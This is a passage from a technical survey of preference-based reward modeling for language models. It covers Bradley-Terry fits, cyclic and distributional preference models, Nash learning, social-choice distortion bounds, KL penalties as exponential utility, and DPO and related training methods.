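Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that many of these errors don't matter. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward only needs the reward to rank them correctly. They call a fitted reward *order-consistent* if it puts every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward. Any such reward is a strictly increasing function of the true reward.

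Their theorem concerns judges who are right more often when the true gap is larger. Let ξ be the chance that a judge orders a given pair correctly. Suppose the fitted reward agrees with the judges' labels in all but a share δε of comparisons, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. Suppose also that ξ is at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε for all but a share κ of pairs. The fitted reward then orders at least

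1 − 4ε − κ − δ

of all pairs correctly. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the reward has to match 99.5% of the labels, and judges have to be right at least 97.3% of the time outside the share κ. The guarantee is then that at least 70% of pairs, minus κ, are in the right order.

The theorem can apply only if the reward matches more than 85% of individual labels, but even a perfect reward model would match at most about 84% of the choices made by InstructGPT's contractors. Although the theorem supports the general idea that accurate labels lead to an accurate order, it gives no guarantee for judgements this noisy.

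Sun and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry fit with an ordinary classifier. They split each comparison into two examples, one labelled "won" and the other "lost", and trained the classifier to predict the label from a single answer. The classifier's log-odds of "won" served as the reward. They tested both methods in over 12,000 runs, with six language models and two sets of prompts from Anthropic. They used existing reward models in place of human judges, and used each fitted reward to pick the best of 500 answers.

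The classifiers usually picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry fit, and their advantage held across datasets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. They also performed better as the error rate rose towards 38%, but the Bradley-Terry fit did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The artificial judges chose according to the logistic formula, so these results show that fitting the formula directly may not be the best way to find good answers with limited data, even when the formula is correct. They don't show that human choices depart from it.

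The reward a classifier learns depends on the opponents in the data. Suppose each answer faces opponents with a reward of 0 or 4, with equal probability. Answers with rewards of 2, 4 and 6 then win 50%, 74% and 94% of the time, so the classifier gives them log-odds of 0, 1.05 and 2.74. This ranks the answers correctly, but the gaps between them are 1.05 and 1.69, when both should be 2.

Losing the sizes of the gaps between rewards matters whenever training does more than pick the top answer. The order of the rewards isn't enough to rank gambles or to train with a KL penalty. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, or rewards of 0, 1 and 10 in the same order. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the answers equal probability, the optimal policy picks the best answer 67% of the time in the first case and over 99.9% in the second.

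### Scoring pairs jointly

To represent cycles, a model has to score the pair instead of giving each answer its own reward. General preference models do this in three steps:

1. A neural network turns each answer i into a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two, x_i and y_i.
2. The model calculates a score for the pair, s(i, j) = x_i y_j − y_i x_j. Swapping the answers reverses the sign.
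3. The chance that a judge picks i over j is σ(s(i, j)).

If y is 1 for every answer, the score becomes x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model with x as the reward. The model can also represent a cycle. If we treat each pair of numbers as an arrow in the plane and place three arrows of length 1.13 at equal angles around a circle, each answer beats the next one 75% of the time.

The two-number model failed to learn cyclic preferences in artificial data that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built from UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Comparing each pair of answers on a different quality produced cycles of three answers, and some datasets added a fourth answer that beat the other three.

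The model represents each answer as an arrow in the plane, and one answer beats another if the second arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first. If one answer beats three others, their arrows all lie within the same half-turn. Each of the three then beats any that lie further anticlockwise, so the model can't learn a cycle among three answers that all lose to a fourth.

A model can instead give each answer an ordinary reward and add a separate term for cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, every pair has log-odds of 1.10. Rewards of 0.73, 0 and −0.73 give differences of 0.73 for the first two pairs and 1.46 for the third. Adding a cyclic term of 0.37 to the first two and subtracting it from the third brings all three to 1.10. Singh and Davidov (2024) develop a statistical model with an explicit cyclic part in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity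 in paired comparisons data*, and report that it can improve prediction. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also separates the two parts, using a model called HRC. On the artificial data, HRC identified the dominant answer faster than the general preference model and reached higher final accuracy. Because the researchers built cycles into that data, these tests show which models can represent cycles, but not that human judgements need such a model.

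### Nash learning from human feedback

A general preference model gives no single reward to maximize, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer, and a policy wins when the judge prefers its answer. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, define the goal as a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

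Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A the highest reward because A has the most wins. But a chatbot that always gives answer A loses 60% of the time to one that always gives C. The Nash policy gives A a sixth of the time, B a sixth and C two thirds. Against A it wins

1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10% + 2/3 × 60% = 50%,

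and the same calculation gives 50% against B and against C. No mixture of the three can beat it more than half the time.

If one answer beats every other more than half the time, the Nash policy always gives that answer. It also avoids the mistake with the buses. If only the plain bus and the car are available, it picks the plain bus, because the plain bus beats the car 51% of the time.

In practice, a developer first trains a preference model on comparisons. The policy and an opponent, such as an earlier copy of the policy, then write answers, and the preference model estimates which will win. Training raises the policy's chance of winning, the opponent changes, and the process repeats. The policy can cycle, switching to C to beat A, then to B to beat C. Raheja and Pochhi describe a remedy called EGPO, which takes a trial step, works out the best direction from there, and applies that direction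 from the original position. This brings the final policy to the Nash solution without averaging over all the earlier ones.

The Nash objective counts only how often a policy wins, so a policy that is slightly better 51% of the time beats one that is far better the other 49%. A reward could capture the size of those differences if the fitted reward gaps were reliable.

### Correcting a misspecified fit

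Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the ordinary reward model but change how they fit it. Their method, VRPO, is meant for two situations: judges may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, or the reward model may be too simple to represent the true reward. It works as follows:

1. Train a more flexible preference model on the same comparisons. This can be a general preference model or a larger reward model.
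2. Calculate the usual logistic loss on the human labels.
3. Subtract the average loss the same pairs would have if the flexible model supplied the labels.
4. Generate many new pairs from the reference policy, label them with the flexible model, and add their average loss.

If the reference policy produced the original answers, the last two terms cancel on average. In any particular dataset, they offset some of the random variation in which pairs appeared and how people labeled them. Ye and colleagues prove that, when the model is wrong, this makes the fitted reward less variable and improves the resulting policy. When the model is right, the advantage disappears in large samples.

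On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, VRPO's answers beat those of nine other methods between 53% and 98% of the time. A 53% win rate is close to a tie, so VRPO's benefit depends heavily on which method it is compared with.

VRPO mainly reduces random error. Its extra terms cancel on average, so with unlimited data it would learn the same reward as the ordinary fit. In the bus example, VRPO would need fewer comparisons to reach a stable estimate, but it would still rank the car above the plain bus.

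## What does the fitted reward stand for when judges disagree?

A fitted reward gives each answer one number, as if a single judge had made all the comparisons. In practice many people make them, and they often disagree. If they disagree because their opinions differ, rather than because they judge noisily from a shared opinion, the fitted reward may not match anyone's opinion or the average opinion.

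### Two groups behind one set of comparisons

Suppose poem A rhymes well, poem B rhymes loosely and poem C doesn't rhyme. Half the judges care about rhyme and give the poems rewards of 6, 3 and 0. The other half don't care and give all three the same reward. Every judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

| Comparison | Judges who care | Judges who don't | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95.3% | 50% | 72.6% |
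| B over C | 95.3% | 50% | 72.6% |
| A over C | 99.8% | 50% | 74.9% |

If the whole group followed the model, the first two rows would imply that A beats C 87.6% of the time. The actual figure is 74.9%, because pooling the judges averages their probabilities, while the model requires log-odds to add. Judges who each follow a logistic model therefore may not follow one as a group.

With only two poems, even this clue is missing. The comparisons split 60–40 if 60% of judges firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, but also if every judge is hesitant and picks A 60% of the time. Both cases give a fitted reward gap of 0.41, even though choosing A would disappoint 40% of judges in the first case and matter little to anyone in the second. A developer could tell the cases apart by asking each judge twice. Firm judges would always repeat their answer, while hesitant judges would repeat it only 52%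 of the time if their two answers were independent.

Raheja and Pochhi report that, in general, pairwise comparisons can't identify the hidden types of judge when judges differ, and developers need rankings of at least three answers. Pairwise comparisons can be enough under stronger assumptions. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, comparisons of every pair among five or more items identify a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry types, apart from exceptional cases. Five is a plausible threshold because it is the smallest number of items that gives at least as many pairs as unknowns. With five items, each type has four reward gaps, and the relative size of the two types adds one more unknown, so there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. With four items, there are seven unknowns and only six pairs.

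### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the instructions they received or a passing mood. They prove that, with hidden context, the standard fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

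The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can represent any set of rewards. It holds because the best fit predicts each item's total wins exactly. When all items face the same opponents, a higher reward means more predicted wins, so the items with more wins must have the higher rewards.

Borda count can differ sharply from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 20 units. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2 units, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is 1.39 higher for leaving it out.

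The fit at least follows the majority in that example, but with three answers it may not. Suppose 60% of judges rank a poem in couplets first, free verse second and a limerick last, while the other 40% rank free verse first, the limerick second and the couplets last. The last two columns show average utilities for two populations, both with these rankings.

| Poem | Borda count | Fitted reward | Average utility, population 1 | Average utility, population 2 |
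|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets | 60% | 1.24 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Free verse | 70% | 1.55 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Limerick | 20% | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

(In population 1 the larger group's utilities, in the order of the table, are 10, 2 and 1, and the smaller group's are 1, 3 and 2. In population 2 they are 10, 9 and 0, and 0, 10 and 1.)

Judges prefer the couplets to each of the other poems 60–40, yet free verse gets the highest reward. This is because every judge prefers free verse to the limerick, which raises free verse's reward above that of the couplets. Without the limerick, the couplets would get the highest reward.

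The poem with the highest fitted reward has well under half the best average utility in population 1, but it is the best poem in population 2. Both populations produce identical comparisons, so no method that uses only comparisons can identify the best poem for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility in general and warn developers not to interpret fitted rewards as expected utilities.

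Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. If the larger group claimed to prefer the limerick to free verse, the Borda count of free verse would fall to 40% and the couplets would win.

The fit ranks answers by average utility when individual judges' departures from the average are independent from answer to answer and equally spread for every answer, under a mild further condition. When some answers divide people more than others, the ranking may not match average utility, because Borda count then tends to give little weight to extreme likes and dislikes. That hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme and dangerous preferences.

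### A spread of rewards for each answer

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning, which fits a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and

P(i is chosen over j) = Φ((m_i − m_j)/√(s_i² + s_j²)).

This is Thurstone's law with unequal spreads. In a second, categorical version, the network assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced reward levels. In both versions, the spread represents disagreement among judges rather than a shortage of data, so more comparisons won't necessarily shrink it. Both also simplify by treating the rewards of two answers as independent draws, even though the same judge evaluates both answers.

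Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some judges had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They did not give the reward model the judges' instructions. In the version with normally distributed rewards, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in reward when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both. The drop with combined data showed that the method had detected the conflict.

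They then used the spread to score answers cautiously, replacing the mean with the 0.01-quantile, the level that an answer's reward falls below only 1% of the time. They tested the reward model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For each prompt, the model scored one safe and one harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often the harmful one scored higher.

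| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

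One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean score than the refusal because it was more helpful, but its scores were also more spread out, so its low quantile was below the refusal's. The improvement came entirely from scoring answers by a low quantile. When answers were scored by their means, both new models did worse than the standard one. The experiment tested only the scores and did not include training a chatbot on them.

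### From the average judge to the worst-off judge

A quantile depends on a single point of the spread. The entropic certainty equivalent uses all of it, and can be taken across judges as well as across chance outcomes. If a share w_k of judges gives an answer the reward r_k, it is

−(1/a) log Σ w_k e^(−a r_k).

Suppose 80% of judges give a bold answer a reward of 5 and 20% give it 0, while everybody gives a bland answer 3.

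| a | Bold answer | Bland answer |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4.00 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3.52 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 3 |

Near a = 0, the formula gives the average of the judges' rewards. As a grows, it approaches the reward of the worst-off judge, and the preferred answer changes from bold to bland at about a = 0.38. It approaches that limit because the sum is at least w e^(−a r_min), where w is the worst-off judges' share and r_min is their reward. The certainty equivalent is therefore at most r_min + log(1/w)/a, and the second term goes to zero as a grows, however small w is.

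This aversion applies to inequality between people and doesn't determine how to treat chance outcomes or errors in the fit. It also requires information that comparisons don't provide, because each group's rewards include a separate arbitrary constant. Adding 10 to all of the minority's rewards raises both answers' averages by 2 units, but the lowest reward is then 5 for the bold answer and 3 for the bland one, so a large value of a now favours the bold answer. To identify who is worst off, someone must first decide how to compare rewards between groups.

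### How much average utility can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average utility a method can lose by learning from comparisons. The paper assumes that users have utilities between 0 and 1 and that each follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same choice precision λ for everyone. (The paper writes β for this precision, not for the coefficient of the KL penalty.) A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the achievable average utility.

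If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)).

The proof constructs a population in which every answer beats every other half the time. With λ = 5, about 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's faint one cancel. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0247 and the others 0.0098, a ratio of about 2.5, but the data can't be used to tell them apart. This happens because the logistic curve flattens, so a gap of 1 moves a user's choice probability by much less than a hundred times as much as a gap of 0.01.

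Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. Its policy wins at least half the time even against the permitted policy with the highest average utility, which limits how much lower its own average utility can be. Standard reward-based training does worse. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most D², but for large λ it is at least about λ, twice the optimum.

| Choice precision λ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee, D | Upper limit for reward-based training without a KL constraint, D² |
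|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A limit on the KL divergence leaves the guarantee for Nash learning unchanged, but the distortion of reward-based training can then grow exponentially with λ. Suppose λ = 10 and one user in 5,000 values answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. If nearly all comparisons set A or B against C, both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often, 0.025% of the time against 0.022% for A. The fit therefore gives B a higher reward than A. If the reference policy hardly ever produces C and the KL limit keeps C rare, the trained policy produces B rather than A, although B's average utility is 500 times lower than A's.

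This case requires an extreme mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the policy can give. When the compared answers come from the reference policy, which is closer to ordinary practice, Gölz and colleagues have only the lower bound of about λ and leave open how much worse it can get.

### Voting rules and one judge per pair

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, offers standards other than average utility. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option by a majority, as the couplets did. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always ranks such an option first, which Borda count does not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences acts as a collective decision rule, and that the usual ones inherit Borda's failures. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's point that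 the analogy is limited, because elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless related answers and changes as the data come in.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on fitted rewards works so well because developers usually pay only one judge to label each pair. Suppose the data contain exactly one judgement for every pair of answers to a prompt. An answer's number of wins is then the number of opponents it beat. An answer that beat all its opponents has the most wins, so the fit ranks it first. If the judgements form a consistent ranking, the fit recovers all of it.

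The theorem is correct, but it applies to the recorded judgements, not the population. In the example with three poems, suppose a different, randomly chosen judge labels each pair. Free verse beats both rivals in 40% of the resulting datasets, the couplets do so in 36%, and the remaining 24% contain a cycle. The fit correctly identifies the recorded winner, but that winner is more often free verse than the couplets, which most people prefer. A neural network shares its weights across prompts, so it averages over many judges wherever the prompts and answers are similar.

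When several judges compare the same pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their votes with a single majority verdict before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks answers by how many opponents they beat (the Copeland rule), which puts the couplets first. This method requires many more judgements and discards the size of each majority.

They also argue that picking a single winner isn't enough for a chatbot, because it can give different answers on different occasions. Under their strictest standard, *group preference matching*, the judges are divided into groups that each fit a Bradley-Terry model, and the chatbot should give each answer as often as the groups would choose it on average, weighted by group size. For the three poems, that means couplets 60% of the time, free verse 40% and the limerick never. Choosing each poem with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its fitted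 reward, gives 38%, 51% and 11% instead, so ordinary reward fitting doesn't satisfy group preference matching.

### Minority preferences under the KL penalty

A minority's preference can disappear even when the fitted reward is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to the KL penalty. The optimal policy's odds of one answer over another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(gap in reward/β). If 60% of people prefer a suggestion of tea and 40% prefer coffee, the correct reward gap is 0.41, so the reference policy's odds of suggesting tea over coffee are multiplied by e^(0.41/β), which grows as β shrinks.

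| Tea under the reference policy | β | Tea after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 10% | 1 | 14% |
| 99% | 1 | 99.3% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98.3% |

Only the first row reproduces people's preferences. In the third row, the 40% who prefer coffee almost never get it. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*. The bias can also work against the majority, as in the second row.

They sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference policy often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Differences in length may explain the reference policy's imbalance, since every additional word lowers a text's probability. These pairs are weaker evidence of lost opinions than the tea example suggests, because a chatbot can word the same opinion in many ways.

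Their solution is to find a replacement for the penalty that makes the policy choose each answer in proportion to e^r. Let π be an answer's probability under the policy and R(π) a bonus added to its reward:

1. At the optimum, r + R(π) + π R′(π) must be the same for every answer.
2. If π is proportional to e^r, then r equals log π plus a constant.
3. Substituting this gives R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant.
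4. The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms don't affect the optimum, which leaves −log π. Training then maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. This is equivalent to using a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every possible text the same probability.

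Most possible texts are gibberish, though, and the first attempt produced a lot of it. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns its text higher probability, reached 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to answers that were reasonably probable under the reference policy, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

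The measure of success was the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, over pairs of answers. The method reduced this from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B with β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or pieces of words). The match also remained poor. A policy that always picked an answer the reward model would choose only 21% of the time would have the same divergence of 1.57.

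### Personalised rewards

Matching the population's preferences satisfies fewer people than always choosing the most popular option. If 60% of people prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee, a chatbot that suggests the drinks in those proportions, regardless of who is asking, gives 52% of people the drink they prefer. Always suggesting tea would satisfy 60%, and tailoring the suggestion to each person's taste would satisfy everyone.

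A personalised reward model takes information about the user as an input, so part of the hidden context becomes observed. Developers can also fit several rewards at once and estimate which one each judge follows, although pairwise data often can't identify the types of judge without further assumptions.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adapts Nash learning instead of fitting a reward. Its policy depends on which groups a user belongs to, as revealed by account settings, for example. Groups can overlap, so training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies. The paper's method trains one policy from one comparison per user, and its distortion approaches the optimal bound D for every group at once. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the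 group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss.

The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure the result. Its average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The guarantee covers only groups that the developer names before training and can recognise when the chatbot is in use.

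## Where does exponential utility enter when a policy is trained on the reward?

Exponential utility enters ordinary RLHF unintentionally, through the KL penalty. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The maximum of this objective is the certainty equivalent that a risk-seeking person with exponential utility would assign to the reference policy's answers. Training doesn't make the policy risk-seeking, though, because the policy chooses its answers and needn't accept whichever one comes up. Applying the same formula to events determined by chance does reward gambling.

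### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the reference policy's probability of answer y, π(y) the new policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. The best new policy follows in four steps:

1. Multiply each reference probability by e^(r(y)/β). The results add up to Z = E[e^(r/β)], where the average is over the reference policy's answers. Dividing by Z gives a proper policy, π*(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β)/Z.
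2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z.
3. Substitute this into the objective. For any policy π, the average reward minus the penalty becomes β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*).
4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, and its value is β log Z.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses the same rearrangement for agents that act over many steps. Written out, the highest value is

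β log E[e^(r/β)].

The entropic certainty equivalent of X is −(1/a) log E[e^(−a X)], where a is the risk aversion. Setting a = −1/β gives β log E[e^(X/β)]. The risk aversion is then negative, so this is the value a risk-seeker would assign to X.

Suppose the reference policy answers a request for a goldfish poem with a dull poem 90% of the time, a decent one 9% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. Their rewards are 0, 2 and 5, so the average reward is 0.23. With β = 1, step 1 gives weights of 0.90, 0.67 and 1.48, which add up to 3.05. The logarithm of 3.05 is 1.11, and dividing the weights by 3.05 gives new probabilities of about 0.30, 0.22 and 0.49.

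| β | a = −1/β | Dull | Decent | Excellent | Average reward | Penalty paid | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.2 | 84.8% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −1 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 48.7% | 2.87 | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 97.4% | 4.91 | 2.20 | 2.71 |

The highest value falls towards the reference policy's average of 0.23 as β grows, and rises towards 5, the reward of the best poem, as β shrinks. Like any value of a, −1/β depends on the units of the reward, and multiplying both β and every reward by 10 leaves the policy unchanged.

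### What the risk-seeking value means

With β = 1, the value of 1.11 is the smallest sure reward that a person with a = −1 would accept in place of one poem drawn at random from the reference policy. This person would choose the draw over a sure reward of 1, even though the draw's average reward is only 0.23.

Training ranks reference policies in the same way, but for a different reason. If the reference policy always writes the same poem, with a reward of 1, the objective can't exceed 1 because training has no other poem to make more likely. With the more varied reference policy, the objective can reach 1.11 because training can make the rare excellent poem common, and the gain in reward is larger than the penalty.

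The objective itself is still linear in reward, so two policies with the same average reward and the same KL divergence score equally well, however widely their rewards vary. If a poem's reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, depending on the reader's mood, only the average of 5 enters the objective. Training therefore treats the poem the same as one whose reward is always 5.

The result changes if the reference policy writes two poems equally often, one with a sure reward of 0 and the other with a sure reward of 10. With β = 5, training raises the better poem's share to 88%. The average reward is 8.81 and the penalty is 1.64, which leaves 7.17, the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between 0 and 10 for someone with a = −0.2. The rewards have the same spread as in the example with the moody reader, but here the policy can produce the better outcome more often.

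The effect of a small change in reward shows the same thing. If the excellent poem's reward rises slightly, the highest value at β = 1 rises by 49% of that amount, which is how often the trained policy writes the poem. The reference policy's average reward rises by only 1% of it. (The formula also needs the exponential average to be finite, which very high rewards on rare answers can prevent.)

### The link between KL penalties and attitudes to risk

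The result holds for any random quantity X, not just a language model's rewards. Let p be the distribution of X and let q be any alternative distribution over the same outcomes. Then

β log E_p[e^(X/β)] = the highest value, over all q, of E_q[X] − β × (KL divergence of q from p),

−β log E_p[e^(−X/β)] = the lowest value, over all q, of E_q[X] + β × (KL divergence of q from p).

The left-hand sides are the entropic certainty equivalents for a = −1/β and a = 1/β. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives both versions in terms of costs, which reverses the signs.

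The coin flip between 0 and 10 shows how the two formulas mirror each other at β = 5:

| Who adjusts the coin | Chance of 10 | Average payoff | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| An optimist | 88% | 8.81 | subtract 1.64 | 7.17 |
| A pessimist | 12% | 1.19 | add 1.64 | 2.83 |

A risk-averse person with exponential utility therefore values a gamble as if an opponent could change its probabilities but incurred a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Engineers make a similar calculation when they design a robust controller for the worst distribution within a fixed KL divergence of their model. According to Bhole and colleagues, the difference is that the engineer sets β directly with exponential utility, whereas in robust control the engineer fixes the limit on the divergence, which determines β.

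RLHF corresponds to the optimist's version because the distribution q is the policy, and training optimizes it. A developer who wanted a risk-averse agent would use the pessimist's version.

Bhole and colleagues also study repeated training, in which the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next. Each round can only improve the original objective, measured without the penalty. In the poem example, two rounds at β = 1 multiply the original probabilities by e^r twice, which gives the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. A moderate penalty in each round therefore doesn't keep the final policy close to the original.

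### DPO removes the exponential average

Calculating Z exactly would require adding up a term for every answer a language model could possibly write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, which avoids this calculation. It starts with the formula for the reward from step 2:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z.

For two answers to the same prompt, Z is the same, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

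r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log(π*(y₁)/p(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂)/p(y₂)).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. Substituting it into the logistic function gives the probability of a judge's choice in terms of the policy and the reference policy, with no separate reward. The loss for one comparison is then

−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/p(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/p(rejected))).

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with β log(π(y)/p(y)) in place of the reward. Developers can minimise it on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. As with a reward model, comparisons that the current fit predicts badly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

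In the poem example with β = 1, the optimal policy implies rewards of −1.11, 0.89 and 3.89, which are the original rewards of 0, 2 and 5 with 1.11 subtracted from each. This shift makes the exponential average under the reference policy equal 1, so the certainty equivalent at a = −1/β is zero. Comparisons within a prompt depend only on the gaps between rewards, so they don't determine the additive constant. DPO fixes it by setting this certainty equivalent to zero for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form, so the method loses no generality.

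DPO has the same optimum as reward-based training, so a small β can lead to preference collapse here too. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, the optimal policy's odds of writing A rather than B are 3 times the reference policy's odds at β = 1, but 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times at β = 0.1. If A wins every recorded comparison, no finite reward gap fits best, just as with a separate reward model. Training then keeps moving the policy's probability of writing B towards zero, whatever the value of β.

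Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on three tasks. For film reviews, they used an automatic measure of positive sentiment as the true reward. Over 22 training runs with varied settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since both methods have the same optimum, this suggests that PPO wasn't reaching it.

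For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to summaries written by people about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. In direct comparisons of the two methods, human judges chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for concise summaries and 47% when they didn't, so DPO's lead was small enough for a change in the instructions to reverse it. Both methods did worse on news articles, which they hadn't trained on, but DPO still beat the reference summaries more often than PPO did, 36% of the time compared with 26%.

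In the third task, a model with 2.8 billion parameters answered users' questions. DPO did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far more computation per question. None of the models in these experiments had more than about 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would work with much larger ones.

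### Estimating the exponential average from samples

The exponential average is hard to calculate exactly but can be estimated, because it is an average over answers from the reference policy, which a developer can sample. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this in a method called A*-PO. They apply it to mathematics, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. There are two stages:

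1. For each problem, the reference policy writes eight answers, and a program calculates V = β log(average of e^(r/β)).
2. The policy being trained writes one answer to each problem. Training then reduces the squared difference between β log(π(y)/p(y)) and r(y) − V.

At the optimum, these two quantities are equal for every answer (step 2 of the derivation), so the optimal policy has zero error no matter which answers the developer samples.

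If one of the eight answers is correct, the estimate of V depends on β as follows:

| β | Estimated value V |
|---|---|
| very large | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | 0.29 |
| 1/8 | 0.74 |
| near 0 | 1 |

With a very large β, V is the share of correct answers. With β near 0, V is 1 if any of the eight answers is correct and 0 otherwise. Brantley and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they lowered the first-stage β towards 1/8. They warn that lowering β even further could lead to overestimating what the policy can achieve.

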